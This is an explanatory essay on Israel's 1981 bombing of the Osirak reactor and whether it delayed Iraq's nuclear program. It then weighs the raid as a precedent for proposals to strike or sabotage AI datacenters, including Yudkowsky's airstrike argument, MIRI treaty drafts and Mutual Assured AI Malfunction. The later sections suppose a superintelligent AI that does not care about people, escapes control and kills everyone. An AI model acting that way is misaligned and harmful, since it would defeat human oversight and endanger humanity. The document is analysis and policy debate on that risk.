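# Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor as a precedent for attacking AI projects

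## What Israel did in 1981, and how the world responded

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, and Israel struck to keep it from getting one. That is why the raid comes up in debates about artificial intelligence. Developers produce AI models through long computations called training runs, the largest of which take place in datacenters, buildings full of computer chips. Some people fear that a future run will produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that nobody could then undo the result. A government that shared this fear might want to destroy the datacenter before that happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, has cited Osirak as a precedent for bombing datacenters, and others expect states to deter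 each other from pursuing superintelligence by threatening sabotage.

### The reactor

Iraq began negotiating with France for a reactor around the end of 1974. It first asked for a gas-graphite model. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) estimates that this model would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France declined, and in 1975 agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor of its Osiris type and a smaller companion reactor. The French combined "Osiris" and "Iraq" to form the name Osirak, while Iraq called the main reactor Tammuz 1. The main reactor had a capacity of 40 megawatts (Reiter gives 70), and its core sat in a pool of ordinary water at the Tuwaitha research centre, southeast of Baghdad.

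*Osirak Redux?* (Raas and Long, 2006) describes two routes to the material for a bomb. The enrichment route raises the share of uranium-235 from about 0.7 percent, its level in natural uranium, to more than 90 percent, and needs no reactor. The plutonium route uses a reactor to turn some uranium into plutonium, which chemists then separate from the spent fuel. Israel worried mainly about the plutonium route. Osirak's fuel was also a concern, because France had agreed to supply uranium enriched to 93 percent, which could be used in a bomb without further enrichment, and shipped about 12 kilograms of it in 1980.

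Iraq had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and so accepted safeguards, which are the inspections and material accounting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Israel had not joined the treaty and had its own nuclear arsenal. The Israelis had some reason to doubt that Iraq's purposes were peaceful. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the French deal "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

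### Diplomacy, sabotage and a vote

Israel objected before the contract was final. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005), a study by an American fighter pilot who interviewed Israeli policymakers, lists about a dozen Israeli exchanges with French officials between 1975 and early 1981. Foreign Minister Yigal Alon raised the matter with the French president and premier in April 1975. From 1977 the Israeli ambassador in Paris pressed for a narrower change, that France send Iraq a new fuel called Caramel, which was not enriched enough for a bomb. The French answered that Caramel was untested and that Iraq had bought something else. In July 1980 Yitzhak Shamir, by then foreign minister, told the French ambassador that Israel would hold France alone responsible for any misuse. The ambassador replied that an Iraqi bomb would be lunacy, since dropping it on Israel would kill thousands of Arabs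 too. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, declined to intercede.

While the diplomats talked, others attacked the project directly. On 6 April 1979 explosives damaged the reactor's core at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast, where it was awaiting shipment. In June 1980 someone murdered Yahya El Mashad, an Egyptian nuclear engineer working for Iraq, in a Paris hotel room. He had come to oversee the first delivery of nuclear material. That August three bombs went off at SNIA Techint, the Italian firm making laboratories where Iraq could have separated plutonium. Scientists and technicians on the project also received threatening letters.

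Israel has not admitted to any of these acts, and the case against it is stronger for some than for others. A "French Ecological Group" claimed the 1979 explosion. Ford reports that European authorities blamed the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, but that the French never caught anyone. Reiter attributes the explosion to Israel without qualification. Ford writes that the press immediately blamed the Mossad for El Mashad's killing, but that the French authorities had doubts. Reiter says only that Israeli agents may have been behind it. Ford reports only suspicion of Israeli involvement in the Italian bombs and the letters.

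Iran made the next attempt on 30 September 1980, when its jets bombed the Tuwaitha site in the first days of its war with Iraq. The CIA judged that they had hit "only secondary buildings", according to the University of Southern California's Dornsife College.

In October 1980, according to the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, the Mossad's chief, Yitzhak Hofi, told Prime Minister Menachem Begin that killings and sabotage could not stop the Iraqi program and that only an air strike would. But Makovsky and Holt-Ivry (2012) write in *Command and Control* that Hofi opposed a strike in 1978 and never changed his mind. The two accounts may be compatible, if Hofi thought covert action was exhausted but still considered an attack unwise, though neither mentions this. The Mossad's other message that month is less open to dispute. Raas and Long report that the agency expected Osirak to be fueled and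 running by June 1981. On 28 October the cabinet voted 10–6 to attack.

### The argument inside the government

Begin had thought a strike necessary since the spring of 1979. Several senior officials opposed it, including Hofi, Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin, Defense Minister Ezer Weizman and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy. Weizman resigned in May 1980 for unrelated reasons, and Begin took over the defense ministry himself, which left fewer dissenters among the decision-makers.

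One disagreement was about how much time Israel had. Saguy thought Iraq needed five to ten years to make the material for a weapon, long enough to keep looking for an alternative to bombing. Begin acted on a worst case of one to two years. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995) gives both ranges as the competing estimates at the time. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, a 1979 Israeli intelligence estimate fell between the two, with a crude device ready to test by 1985.

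The difference between the estimates mattered because France might stop helping Iraq in the meantime. François Mitterrand became president of France in May 1981, and Shimon Peres, who led Israel's Labor opposition, believed he had an understanding with Mitterrand to end French nuclear help to Iraq. Israel had time to wait and see whether Peres was right if Saguy's estimate was correct, but probably not if Begin's was.

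RAND finds that the strike's Israeli supporters and opponents differed most over its political consequences. The opponents expected American and international condemnation, and at worst the loss of US aid. They feared that a raid would reunite the Arab states just after Israel's peace with Egypt, or even reconcile Iraq with Iran. They also feared that Iraq might bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona in return. Some worried that a norm of bombing reactors might encourage the Soviet Union to attack Israel's nuclear sites. Ariel Sharon, the agriculture minister and a supporter of the strike, pointed out that hardly anyone had objected when Iran bombed Tuwaitha.

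Instead of diplomacy or bombing, Israel could have let Iraq proceed and relied on its own nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Begin rejected this option. A handful of nuclear bombs on its main cities would have destroyed Israel as a state, and Israeli leaders thought Saddam Hussein might attack even if he expected retaliation. Begin had also lost much of his family in the Holocaust, and Moshe Nissim, a minister at the time, later recalled that this memory "tipped the scales".

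A running reactor builds up radioactive material in its core, and a bomb that broke the core open would scatter it. Begin argued that a raid on a working Osirak would have covered Baghdad with radiation, and that no Israeli government could have ordered one. Israel therefore had to strike before the reactor started up or give up the option. RAND observes that this deadline put Israeli leaders under something like the time pressure of an imminent attack, although the Iraqi threat was still years away.

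Begin seems to have overstated the danger. Warren Donnelly of the US Congressional Research Service concluded that bombing the reactor with conventional weapons while it was operating would very probably not have exposed people in Baghdad to lethal radiation, though it might have exposed people at the site to it. French technicians said after the strike that they had not planned to start the reactor until the end of 1981, about six months later than the Mossad expected.

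The election due in mid-1981 set a second deadline. Begin's Likud party looked likely to lose, and he did not believe a Labor government would attack. Even so, he held off for nearly eight months after the cabinet vote, largely to win over Yadin, who was threatening to resign.

### The raid

Eight F-16s carried two bombs each, and F-15s protected them. They took off from Etzion airbase in the Sinai and flew low across southern Jordan and northern Saudi Arabia. The bombs weighed 2,000 pounds and had no guidance, so the pilots had to get close. About four miles from the reactor, they climbed to five thousand feet and then dived at it. By Raas and Long's count, at least eight of the sixteen bombs struck the containment dome. The attack lasted less than two minutes, and every aircraft returned. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. The bombing wrecked the reactor, but scholars still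 dispute whether it delayed an Iraqi nuclear weapon.

Iraq did not retaliate. It was nine months into a war with Iran and would have struggled to sustain a second front against Israel. The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* gives this as the main explanation and adds that no other major Arab state, including Egypt, responded aggressively. Tom Moriarty, a US Air Force intelligence analyst, argued in 2004 that Israel had gambled that the war had made Iraq willing to tolerate more provocation. An Iranian raid in April 1981 had also reduced Iraq's ability to retaliate by hitting some of the long-range bombers it could have sent against Israel. The lack of retaliation is therefore weak evidence about how a state would respond without these constraints.

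### Condemnation, and its limits

Israel claimed self-defence. It announced on 8 June that Iraq meant the reactor to produce atomic bombs for use against Israel, and that the reactor was close to operating (a copy of the announcement is in a British Foreign Office file, *Pages 135-136 from FCO 84179*, 2023). International law generally accepts preemptive strikes as self-defence and rejects preventive ones. A preemptive strike is meant to stop an attack that the striking state believes is imminent, as when Israel attacked Egypt in 1967. A preventive strike is meant to stop a threat that may arise later, usually because the striking state expects the balance of power to shift against it. RAND calls Osirak "a classic preventive attack", and Time's *Attack - and Fallout* reported that almost no expert thought an Iraqi bomb counted as an "imminent danger", whether it was one year away or ten.

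The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)* on 19 June, with the United States voting in favour. The resolution "strongly condemns" the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and calls on Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats in future. It notes the IAEA's testimony that Iraq had applied safeguards satisfactorily, and describes the raid as a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It also calls on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards and declares Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress", but imposes no sanctions.

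The IAEA went a little further. Its board condemned the raid on 12 June, and in September its General Conference suspended technical assistance to Israel. A motion to suspend Israel itself failed a year later. The conference then rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, and the American delegates walked out and the United States stayed away from the agency until February 1983, as the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* recounts from declassified files.

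The United States penalised Israel only briefly. Israel had flown American F-16s, which it had agreed to use only for defence, and the Reagan administration suspended deliveries of more. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted harsher measures. Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn Israel loudly but "draw the line on punishment", and Haig's approach won. Officials had meanwhile learned that Israel had given the previous administration clear signs of what it intended, which made it awkward to act surprised. The suspension would have ended in July, but Israel used American jets to bomb targets in Beirut, and it continued into August.

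Begin was closer to the truth than his opponents on the question that had most divided his cabinet, since the US alliance survived and the aid continued. But CIA analysts wrote in July that the raid had badly set back American efforts to get Arabs and Israelis to negotiate, and had opened opportunities for the Soviet Union (CIA 1981). In Israel, Begin's Likud party won the election on 30 June.

According to RAND, Begin expected Iraq to rebuild and predicted that his successors, relying on "the precedent we set", would bomb any new reactor before it could start. This approach became the Begin doctrine, Israel's declared policy of denying weapons of mass destruction to its enemies, by force if necessary. Ford states it more narrowly, as a refusal to let any hostile neighbour build a reactor that threatens Israel's survival. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear facility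 at al-Kibar in Syria.

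## Did the raid delay or spur an Iraqi bomb?

Iraq never replaced Osirak, and it had no nuclear weapon when a US-led coalition went to war with it in January 1991 over its invasion of Kuwait. Supporters of the raid think Iraq had no weapon because it never replaced the reactor. Critics reply that Osirak would have been a poor source of bomb material, and that the raid drove Saddam Hussein to start the secret program that later brought Iraq close to a weapon.

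### The case for delay

The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in a New York Times article, which the Foreign Policy Association quotes in order to rebut, that the raid closed the quick plutonium route to a bomb and left Iraq with slower enrichment. In his account, the Gulf War came before Iraq had finished and exposed the enrichment program, which was then destroyed, and Saddam gave up. Kenneth Pollack, formerly of the US National Security Council, agrees that the raid "merely set back" the program, but thinks the delay was just long enough to keep Saddam from ever getting a bomb.

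Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making "our job easier in Desert Storm". Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by up to 15 years. The Israeli analyst Ephraim Kam told Israel National News that without the raid, Iraq would probably have had a bomb before it invaded Kuwait, and the United States would then probably not have fought Iraq. Ford estimates that Israel gained at least five to ten years.

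Reiter, who thinks the raid failed, calls a 2004 article by Jeremy Tamsett the best-argued defence of it. Tamsett argues that Iraq could not overcome the supply, scientific and engineering problems of enrichment, and that enrichment used up money and people that Iraq might otherwise have put into secret plutonium reactors.

### The case that it backfired

Reiter gives three reasons for doubting the raid's success. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Inspectors or French technicians would probably have noticed any attempt to do so, and France would then have cut off the fuel. The raid may also have made Saddam want a bomb more.

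Betts goes further in *The Osirak fallacy* (2006), writing that there is "no evidence" of any delay. Iraq had not begun to build a plant that could separate plutonium from the reactor's fuel on a significant scale, and without one Osirak was of little use for a bomb. Betts had predicted in 1981 that the raid would increase interest in nuclear weapons throughout the Arab world. That August, the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid had set Iraq back "temporarily" but might also have heightened its interest in a weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

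Iraq's next steps fit this worry. In September 1981 Saddam brought Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, back from prison and told him Iraq needed a way to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. IAEA inspectors could then keep confirming that Osirak was a ruin while Iraqi scientists worked in secret elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disguise and scatter their facilities, and to build walls that would blow away in an air raid and leave a frame they could quickly repair.

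Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian scholar, interviewed Jafar and other Iraqi scientists after the US invasion of 2003. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) finds that the attack had "mixed effects". It triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but it also forced that program onto a harder and slower technical route. She therefore accepts part of Kuperman's argument, but she thinks the "transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts mattered most. Carpenter and Grufman (2011) quote this passage in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*.

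### Could Osirak have made enough plutonium in secret?

The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one bomb. If the reactor made 7 kg a year, Iraq would have needed about 14 months to produce that much. At a tenth of that rate, it would have needed more than 11 years. The published estimates, most of which Reiter collects, differ by more than a factor of ten.

| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
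|---|---|---|
| CIA (1983) | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists (1979) | 2 kg | 4 years |
| French | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli | 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA (1983), with a uranium blanket around the core | 10 kg | about 10 months |
| Tamsett (2004) | 25 kg | about 4 months |

The two CIA figures help explain the spread. Iraq could have raised the output tenfold by surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium, which would absorb stray neutrons and turn partly into plutonium. But the CIA strongly believed that this would be difficult to hide from the French and the IAEA. Iraq probably could not have made plutonium both quickly and secretly, though it could perhaps have done one or the other.

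Even the slower methods would have been hard to hide. French technicians were to work at the reactor continuously until 1989, and IAEA inspectors would have come every two to four weeks. Reiter reports that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods, weighing up to 20 kg each, in and out of the reactor pool. The Iraqis would also have had to falsify the operating records and explain to France why they needed so much fuel. Richard Wilson, a physicist who inspected the wreck, told Dawn that he challenged "any scientist in the world" to show how Iraq could have developed a weapon there.

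Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued that the inspections would have failed. Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months after the Iranian raid of 1980, and other sceptics pointed out that it could blind the cameras by imposing a wartime blackout. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed on site in 1980 and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. His answer is good for as long as the French were there, but weaker for the years after 1989, or if Saddam had expelled everyone. Imad Khadduri, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, says that even then Iraq would have had too little fresh fuel to continue.

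Braut-Hegghammer argues in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how, which it could later apply to a larger plutonium reactor outside safeguards. If so, Israel was right that Iraq was moving toward a bomb but wrong about how soon this reactor could produce one.

### Did Iraq have a weapons program before 1981?

Saddam wanted a bomb. From 1978 he repeatedly told aides in private that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* (2012). But Iraq had no dedicated organisation, staff or funding for acquiring them before June 1981, Braut-Hegghammer wrote in a 2010 column quoted at length in Shepard's *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011). Saddam had also jailed Jafar and another senior scientist, Hussain al-Shahristani,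 which suggests that he was not running a bomb project at the time.

Jafar later told UN inspectors that Iraq could not have carried out its enrichment program without the attack. Albright, who took part in the inspections, reports this in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997). The statement calls for some skepticism, because Iraqi officials had reason to present the program as a response to Israeli aggression. Albright adds that Iraqi scientists were already evaluating enrichment before the raid. According to the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons programs after the 2003 invasion, Iraq also began buying large quantities of uranium in 1979 and did not report all of it to the IAEA. It is fairly safe to conclude that the raid turned a loose ambition into an organised project sooner than would otherwise have happened. It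 is much less clear that Iraq would never have started one without the raid.

Critics of the raid often say that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Reiter's sources for these figures are Jafar's memoir and a 2003 television interview with Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear physicist who defected. Hamza is a doubtful witness. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who ran the program in the late 1980s, called him a "professional liar". Khadduri and the former UN inspector Scott Ritter said that Hamza had generally not worked on weapons. Albright once wrote an article with Hamza but came to think that he exaggerated. Richard Perle and James Woolsey, both former senior US officials, have defended him. Hamza's statements also support both sides of the debate. Ford cites him for a staff of 12,000 within six years of the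 raid, and he has said that Israel "made a mistake" in bombing Osirak, but he has also said that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 without the raid.

The "after" figures have independent support. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), estimate that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have had a total value of $5–10 billion. But these figures cover a decade of work. The Iraq Survey Group found that the enrichment office set up in January 1982 had at most several hundred staff, and that Iraq took serious steps only near the end of its war with Iran in 1988. Most of the growth therefore came years after the raid, which may not have been its main cause.

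### The bombs, France and the war with Iran

If France had rebuilt the reactor, the raid would have gained Israel only a few years. The Israeli scholar Shai Feldman estimated the gain at three to four years in 1982, when a replacement still seemed likely. Soon after the raid, François Mitterrand had spoken of strict conditions on any new reactor, and Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for one. But France soon insisted that a rebuilt reactor would get only Caramel, the fuel too weakly enriched for a bomb, and in January 1984 it shelved the plan.

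Iraq lost Osirak permanently because Israel bombed it and France withdrew. It is hard to know how much the bombing contributed to France's withdrawal. Mitterrand had taken office just before the raid and already wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports than his predecessors had, so France might have insisted on Caramel fuel even without the raid. Reiter finds no solid evidence that the attack changed French policy on the fuel.

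Iraq also tried to replace the reactor on its own. In 1985 it secretly began a project to build a plutonium-producing reactor cooled and moderated with heavy water, and planned to salvage pumps and heat exchangers from Osirak's wreckage. The design never got beyond theoretical studies, and Iraq gave it up around 1988 because enrichment looked more promising.

Enrichment was slow too. In 1981 the Iraqis chose electromagnetic separation, a method from the American bomb project of the Second World War. A magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter uranium-235 curves more sharply than the rest, so a collector can catch it separately. The physics was published and exporting countries did not restrict sales of the main equipment, but the method needed a lot of labour and wasted uranium. Iraq did not sign the contract for its first production plant, at Tarmiya, until 1987. Gas centrifuges,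 which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, had looked too difficult in 1981. They became feasible after German engineers brought European designs to Baghdad in 1988.

The war with Iran drained Iraq's money throughout these years and would have done so whichever route to a bomb Iraq took. Supporters who credit the raid with the whole decade of delay are including delay caused by the war, the French decision and Iraq's own mismanagement.

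### How close Iraq was in 1991

When the coalition attacked, Iraq was producing only micrograms of enriched uranium at Tarmiya and had a single centrifuge running on a test stand, according to the Iraq Survey Group. Tarmiya was meant to produce 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. Albright thinks it would have made its first 15 kg in 1992 at the earliest, and more likely in 1993 or later. Davis and Kay put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

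Betts's claim that one more year of patience might have given Saddam a bomb looks too strong for Iraq's main program, though a shortcut might have been faster. In August 1990 the Iraqi leadership ordered scientists to take the country's safeguarded, highly enriched reactor fuel, enrich part of it further and build one weapon within six months. By January 1991 they were several months behind, and Albright doubts that they could have finished before the summer or the end of that year. The Iraq Survey Group lists serious obstacles even to this shortcut.

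This shortcut complicates both sides' arguments. The fuel included the 12 kg that France had supplied for Osirak, which the raid left intact, so Israel destroyed the reactor and missed the material that later offered the quickest way to a bomb. But Saddam's readiness to divert safeguarded fuel supports the Israelis who had never trusted the safeguards.

Reiter also argues that Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 even with Osirak, because its scientists had not solved weapon design problems such as how to shape the explosives that compress the core. But Albright reports that Iraq formally decided to build weapons only in 1988, when it expected to have enriched uranium within a few years. If it had been collecting plutonium earlier, it might have started the design work earlier.

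The raid probably closed off a route to the bomb that Iraq was unlikely to complete unnoticed, and sped up a secret effort that was on course to succeed in the 1990s. Israel avoided facing an Iraqi bomb because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which nobody could have counted on in 1981.

### Other strikes on nuclear programs

Carpenter and Grufman report that Braut-Hegghammer considers Iraq's case unique and warns against using it to predict the effect of other strikes. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examine 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They find that peacetime strikes delayed the target's program by a "rather modest" amount, and that wartime strikes delayed it less. The strikes that succeeded came long before the threat was imminent, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

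Wartime attackers often missed their targets or did not know where they were. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian heavy-water plant in November 1943 and set back production by a few months. In 1991 the coalition bombed nearly all of Iraq's key nuclear facilities, but it never found the site where Iraqi engineers were developing centrifuges. UN inspectors had to find and dismantle what was left.

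Ford calls Osirak a "one-time" benefit because governments that had watched the raid would bury, harden and scatter their own facilities. Israel's 2007 strike on Syria, three years after he wrote, is a partial exception. Syria depended on a single reactor, which it was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help, and it bulldozed the site after the strike. The Arms Control Association concludes that bombing can end a program if the target lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. Braut-Hegghammer similarly hypothesizes that states at an early stage may give up, while those that can already make their own bomb material may speed up.

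Iran could make its own centrifuges when Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. That September the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of Iran's installed centrifuges, almost 22,000, along with its ability to make more. They did far more damage than Israel did in 1981, and further strikes followed in 2026. But Iranian engineers still know how to build centrifuges, and the bombing may have given their leaders a stronger motive. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (2025), points out that Saddam found a nuclear deterrent more attractive after the raid. Outsiders discovered what Iraq had done after Osirak only about ten years later, as a result of a war. A lack of visible rebuilding in Iran in late 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that it has stopped.

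## The arguments for striking or threatening AI projects

There are two main arguments for using or threatening force against AI projects. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, so he wants a coalition of states to ban the training of powerful AI everywhere and to bomb any datacenter that defies the ban. In the other argument, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rival states would act out of self-interest, each threatening to sabotage the others' bids for AI dominance, ideally without having to carry out the threat. Yudkowsky cites Osirak as a precedent, but the paper that introduced MAIM does not mention the strike.

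### Yudkowsky's case for airstrikes

Yudkowsky made his argument in TIME on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. He had declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little.

He started from the claim that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Nobody knows how to make such an AI care about people, he argued, and one that did not care would use the planet for its own purposes. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first failure with such an AI. Nobody can calculate beforehand which training run would produce one.

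If Yudkowsky is right, it makes no difference who builds the AI, and a moratorium would have to be worldwide and indefinite, with no exception for governments or militaries. He proposed that states cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, lower the cap as training methods become more efficient, and track every sale of GPUs, the chips used for most AI training.

Yudkowsky argued that if a country still refused to join, the members should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He said they should do this even to a country with nuclear weapons, and accept "some risk of nuclear exchange".

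This last step depends heavily on how sure one is of the first. Suppose a datacenter would cause human extinction with probability *p*, and bombing it would remove that danger but start a nuclear war with probability *q*, killing a fraction *f* of humanity. Bombing then lowers expected deaths if *q* × *f* is less than *p*. Someone who puts *p* close to 1, as Yudkowsky does, will accept almost any risk of war. Someone who puts *p* at 1 percent, and expects a nuclear war to kill half of humanity, should accept at most a 2 percent chance of starting one. If the builders start again in secret, as Iraq did, the strike removes only part of the danger and so justifies less risk of war.

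Critics pointed out that most international agreements, including those against nuclear proliferation, bind only the states that sign them. In a clarification on Twitter two days after the article, Yudkowsky agreed and called an alliance that declares its intent to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary". But he cited Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent, adding that without it Iraq "might well have possessed nuclear weapons" when it invaded Kuwait.

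The claim that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program is disputed, and Reiter and Betts reject it. Yudkowsky needs the claim if he means that such bombing works, but not if he means only that a state once bombed a facility to stop a dangerous technology and got away with it.

Israel was also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it attacked Iraq, which was a member. In Yudkowsky's plan, by contrast, countries that have signed an AI treaty would attack one that has not.

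### Would it be lawful?

Some critics who thought Israel had been right to attack still rejected the comparison. They argued that the raid was unlawful and no treaty authorised it, so it is not a precedent for a treaty that licenses attacks on states outside it. Governments that worried about the spread of nuclear weapons never signed an agreement to bomb every suspicious reactor, and the weapons spread less than many experts had feared.

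The day before Yudkowsky mentioned Osirak, he answered people who accused him of calling for violence. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force and that he had only been frank about what the treaty he wanted would involve. He insisted that the difference between lawful and unlawful force matters. Osirak is an awkward example for him because the Security Council condemned the raid. It doesn't quite contradict his position, since he also wrote that one can make a case for some unlawful force, such as that of John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery. But on that reading Osirak shows at most that an unlawful strike can be justified, and gives no reason to think that states would agree to make such strikes lawful.

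Later proposals are meant to give such strikes a legal basis. In 2025 Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The book's companion website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of the number used to train GPT-4, and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

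Article XII lets any member act on credible evidence of such an attempt by another member or an outsider. These "Protective Actions" include cyber operations, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. A 15-member council reviews each action afterwards. A country that withdraws from the treaty can still be a target.

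Israel would have met several of these conditions in 1981. It had tried diplomacy for six years, it hit a single site, and it announced its reasons the next day. It would have had more trouble meeting the requirement for credible evidence, because the IAEA testified that Iraq had applied safeguards satisfactorily.

The draft bases the right to attack on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which it says may require "pre-emptive actions". By the usual definitions, most of these attacks would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, since they would respond to a training run that might lead to superintelligence, not to an imminent attack. A supporter could reply that a training run that might kill everyone is itself an attack, but this will persuade only governments that already accept Yudkowsky's first premise. The Security Council did not accept Israel's own claim of self-defence.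 The draft commits its members not to treat one another's Protective Actions as aggression, but that commitment would not bind a country outside the treaty.

MIRI's governance team made a similar proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which starts from a deal between the United States and China. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The team argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate global enforcement, so the proposal does not depend on Yudkowsky's near-certainty. But that figure covers AI development as a whole, and the risk from any one datacenter could be much smaller.

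MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement partly as a way to avoid war. States that grasped the danger might attack AI projects even without an agreement, and the agreement would give them inspections and a way to settle disputes first. The *Summary* cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Security Council can authorise force, as a precedent for lawful military action. That is a firmer legal basis than Osirak offers, but any permanent member can veto such a resolution, including Russia, the holdout in Yudkowsky's example.

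MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition, like those former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat, and considers the usual comparison with nonproliferation agreements inadequate. Osirak is a poor example of such a coalition, because Israel attacked alone and its main ally voted to condemn the strike.

### Would it start a nuclear war?

Some readers took the TIME article as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky denied this and said he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. The coalition would bomb with conventional weapons, and the nuclear risk would come from the other side's response. He argued that the coalition should announce in advance exactly what it would attack, because he thought a lack of such clarity started both world wars. In his example, Britain, the United States and China face a Russian plan to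 build a large datacenter. If Russia wrongly believed that a nuclear threat would make them back down, it would go ahead, and they would bomb the datacenter.

Clear warnings prevent wars that start from a misunderstanding, but they help less when the other country understands the warning and refuses to comply. Critics argued that a nuclear power would probably think an ultimatum was a bluff, or fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums. It might then speed up its AI work and hide its datacenters. The critics also argued that governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war would have better options, such as cutting off the country's chip supply and spending vast sums on making AI safe.

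The draft treaties put sanctions and other pressure first, so much of the disagreement is about what to do if these fail. Yudkowsky calls his policy a horrible last resort and does not expect governments to adopt it. He defends it by arguing that a few nuclear powers could conceivably agree to something extraordinary, whereas a plan that needs every country to sign voluntarily is impossible.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

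Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that a government that sees a rival racing toward superintelligence has reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, because the government's survival is at risk whether or not the rival can control the AI. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. They also argue that a state that expects sabotage has less reason to race.

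MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear states hold back because the victim of an attack could destroy the attacker in return. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival from getting what it wants, rather than to punish an attack after it happens. A state that carried out this threat would be making a preventive attack, as Israel did.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to kinetic attacks on datacenters, which they consider "likely unnecessary". If Israel was behind the sabotage of 1979 and 1980, it escalated in a similar way and still ended up bombing the reactor.

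In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in what The Intercept (2026) describes as the first deliberate attack on private-sector datacenters in military history. Iran was retaliating in its war with the United States and Israel, not trying to stop a training run, so the attack provides little evidence about whether a state would start a conflict for that purpose.

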